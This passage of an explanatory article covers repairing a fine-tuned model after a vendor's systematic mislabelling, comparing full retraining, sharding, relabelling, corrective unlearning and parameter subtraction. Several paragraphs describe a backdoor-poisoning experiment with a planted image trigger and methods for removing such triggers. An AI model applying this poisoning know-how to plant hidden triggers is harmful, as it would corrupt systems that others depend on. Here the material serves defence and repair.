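In full retraining, Company E fine-tunes Company D's base model again with batch A corrected or removed. Since the mistake entered during fine-tuning, Company E doesn't have to repeat Company D's much more expensive pretraining. If all the bad data is known, full retraining is the standard against which researchers measure faster repairs.

### The cost of retraining in shards

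A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into parts called shards and training a separate model on each. The models' answers are then combined, for example by vote. If bad data turns up, only the models trained on it need retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues published such a method in 2021. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as exact unlearning, because the new model is not trained on the deleted data.

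The saving depends on how the bad rows are distributed. If there are *S* equal shards and *r* bad rows fall into them at random, the expected share of the models to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ʳ

Suppose training all the models costs $10,000 and there are 20 shards:

| Bad rows | Expected share to retrain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $500 |
| 10 | 40% | $4,000 |
| 50 | 92% | $9,200 |
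| 3,000 | 100% | $10,000 |

Fifty scattered errors are enough to remove almost all the saving. But if Company E groups rows into shards by batch, batch A's 20,000 rows fill only four of the 20 shards. Retraining those four models costs $2,000, no matter how many rows are wrong.

Keeping batches together can also limit the original damage. If the tickets are distributed at random, each shard gets about 150 Spanish tickets, all labelled "spam", so all 20 models learn the mistake. If batch A stays together, only four models learn it. The other 16 were never trained on a Spanish ticket, but if the base model's ability to process Spanish carries over to them, they may outvote the four.

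Sharding has considerable disadvantages. Each model learns from only 5% of the data, which may make it less accurate, and running 20 models costs about 20 times as much as running one model of that size. Votes are easy to count for a ticket's category but not for a written answer, so sharding suits a small classifier better than a large language model. Company E would also have to choose sharding before knowing of any fault in the data.

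### Further training on corrected examples

Company E could instead relabel the Spanish tickets and briefly train the existing model on them, mixed with ordinary examples so that it doesn't get worse at other tasks. OpenAI reversed most of a model's emergent misalignment by briefly training it on correct data, though this mainly restored the model's general behaviour.

In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, De Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared quick repairs with full retraining on image classifiers. In their main tests, on small images, they knew which labels were wrong. They trained the original models for 200 passes through the data and ran each repair for only 10. When labelling errors depended only on an image's class, further training on the correctly labelled images worked almost as well as full retraining.

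When errors depended on an image's content, as batch A's depend on language, including the bad images with random labels worked better. The random labels break the link the model has learned between those images and their wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, with half the labels wrong, the method came within about three percentage points of full retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

De Santana and Cordeiro also used Food-101N, a collection of 310,009 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. Random relabelling took 41 minutes and reached 73.10% accuracy, about one point below full retraining, which took 422 minutes. They ran each method only once on this dataset. Random relabelling is useful when the correct labels aren't known. Company E can have a Spanish speaker supply the correct labels, which should teach the model more.

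Removing bad data can lower accuracy. In one test, 60% of the training images were irrelevant pictures with arbitrary labels. The original model scored 95.11%, and a model retrained without those pictures scored 90.98%. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the pictures still taught the network something about images in general. The 17,000 English tickets in batch A are more valuable than those pictures because their labels are correct, so Company E should keep them if it can separate them from the Spanish ones.

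### When only some of the wrong labels are known

In most investigations, nobody knows where all the errors are. Goel and colleagues study this problem under the name corrective unlearning, which means removing the effects of bad data from a trained model after identifying only part of that data. They define the identified share as

α = number of bad examples found / number of bad examples in the training data

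One of their experiments closely resembles a misunderstanding of the guidelines. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, then retrained after removing some of the swapped images. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as they removed more, partly because each deletion increased the correct labels' lead. With 20% of the errors removed, the data contains 2,500 correctly labelled cats and 2,000 mislabelled ones.

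Another experiment imitated an attack by adding a small white pattern to 500 images and labelling them all as the same class. Retraining without the identified images did nothing to remove this backdoor when less than 80% of the altered images had been identified. The model still learned to associate the pattern with that class from the remaining ones, and no other examples showed the pattern with a different label.

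The mislabelling in Batch A is an honest mistake, but it resembles the backdoor in this respect if the batch contains all the Spanish tickets. The table shows what would remain if Company E found some of its 3,000 wrong labels and deleted or corrected those rows.

| Share found | Spanish labels after deletion | Spanish labels after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,400 wrong, 0 correct | 2,400 wrong, 600 correct |
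| 60% | 1,200 wrong, 0 correct | 1,200 wrong, 1,800 correct |
| 80% | 600 wrong, 0 correct | 600 wrong, 2,400 correct |
| 100% | None | 3,000 correct |

If Company E deletes the wrong Spanish labels it finds, any Spanish labels left in the data will still be wrong. If it corrects them instead, most of the Spanish labels will be right once it has found more than half the errors. Retraining on the corrected data should then teach the model to sort most Spanish tickets properly, although it may still memorise some of the mistakes.

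Good records can solve much of this problem. Suppose an expert finds 30 of the 3,000 wrong labels. If the catalogue shows that all 30 are on Spanish tickets from batch A, Company E can set aside every Spanish ticket in that batch. That raises α from 1% to 100% without anyone finding the other 2,970 errors individually. Company E would also lose any correct Spanish labels in the batch, at least until somebody checked them.

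### Corrective unlearning without full retraining

Goel and colleagues also tested faster methods, including selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which finds parameters that are unusually important to the known bad examples and reduces their values. SSD removed the effect of the white pattern when only 10% of the altered images had been identified. But it failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels, and after it removed the backdoor in CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaffected images was about nine percentage points lower.

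Their explanation is that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. A vendor's systematic mistake may be more like the confusion between cats and dogs, so Company E shouldn't rely on SSD. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the method's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%, but that was also for removing deliberate triggers.

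Results for ordinary label errors are mixed. De Santana and Cordeiro report that random relabelling still helps when only some of the content-dependent errors are known. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the developer had found every flipped label in CIFAR-10. Even so, one of the methods it tested no longer maintained accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *COLUR* (2025) follows unlearning with another round of training on labels the model is confident about, and reports lower error rates than methods that only unlearn. That could backfire on batch A, because a model that has learned a systematic mistake is often confident about it.

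Company F may have the model but not Company E's data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method for this situation. Company F would write some new Spanish tickets, deliberately label them "spam" and briefly train a copy of the model on them, which makes the fault worse. It would then move the original model in the opposite direction:

θ(repaired) = θ(faulty) − *c* × [θ(worse) − θ(faulty)]

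Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters, and *c* controls the strength of the correction. If *c* is too small, the fault remains, and if it is too large, the model loses useful abilities. Mozafari and colleagues report that the method recovers much of the accuracy lost to label errors.

The subtraction method needs neither the original data nor a list of its errors, but Company F must know what kind of mistake to imitate. If it knows that and has someone who reads Spanish, it could label the new tickets correctly and train on those instead. The method would be more useful when people can reproduce a mistake but can't easily supply the right answers.

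Goel and colleagues, de Santana and Cordeiro, and Mozafari and colleagues all tested image classifiers. Their accuracy and efficiency figures may not apply to a language model that writes instructions for a business partner. Fully retraining the fine-tuned model is therefore probably safer for Company E.

### Retesting the model and telling others

Company E should test the repaired model on Spanish tickets from outside batch A, labelled by someone who did not use the vendor's guidelines. If the model labels all 60 tickets in a random sample correctly, Company E can be 95% confident that its error rate on such tickets is below about 5%. The sample should include real spam, because a model that never labels a Spanish message as spam would pass a test containing only genuine requests.

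The tests should also cover tickets in English and other languages, because a repair can damage abilities unrelated to the fault. Company F can then return Spanish messages to the system gradually. A person could at first check every message the model marks as spam, and later only a random sample.

A forward search through Company E's lineage graph can't find copies of batch A outside the company. The vendor may have sold the same tickets elsewhere or applied the same false rule to another client's data, so Company E should ask the vendor to warn its other customers. Company F needs to review the Spanish messages that the system has already discarded, because they will remain unanswered even after the model is repaired.

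A warning to other companies about batch A should give the false rule, the affected language, the version of the guidelines, the delivery date and the hashes of the affected rows, rather than the attacker's methods and traces that security teams usually share. Another company could use the hashes to check for exact copies without seeing any customer's message. Companies with different tickets from the same vendor would find no matching hashes, but they could still look for the false rule.

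The AI Safety Institute proposes a shared early-warning network for AI faults, with limits on who sees which details and a procedure for correcting false alarms. The correction procedure matters because a mistaken warning could lead many companies to quarantine good data at the same time.
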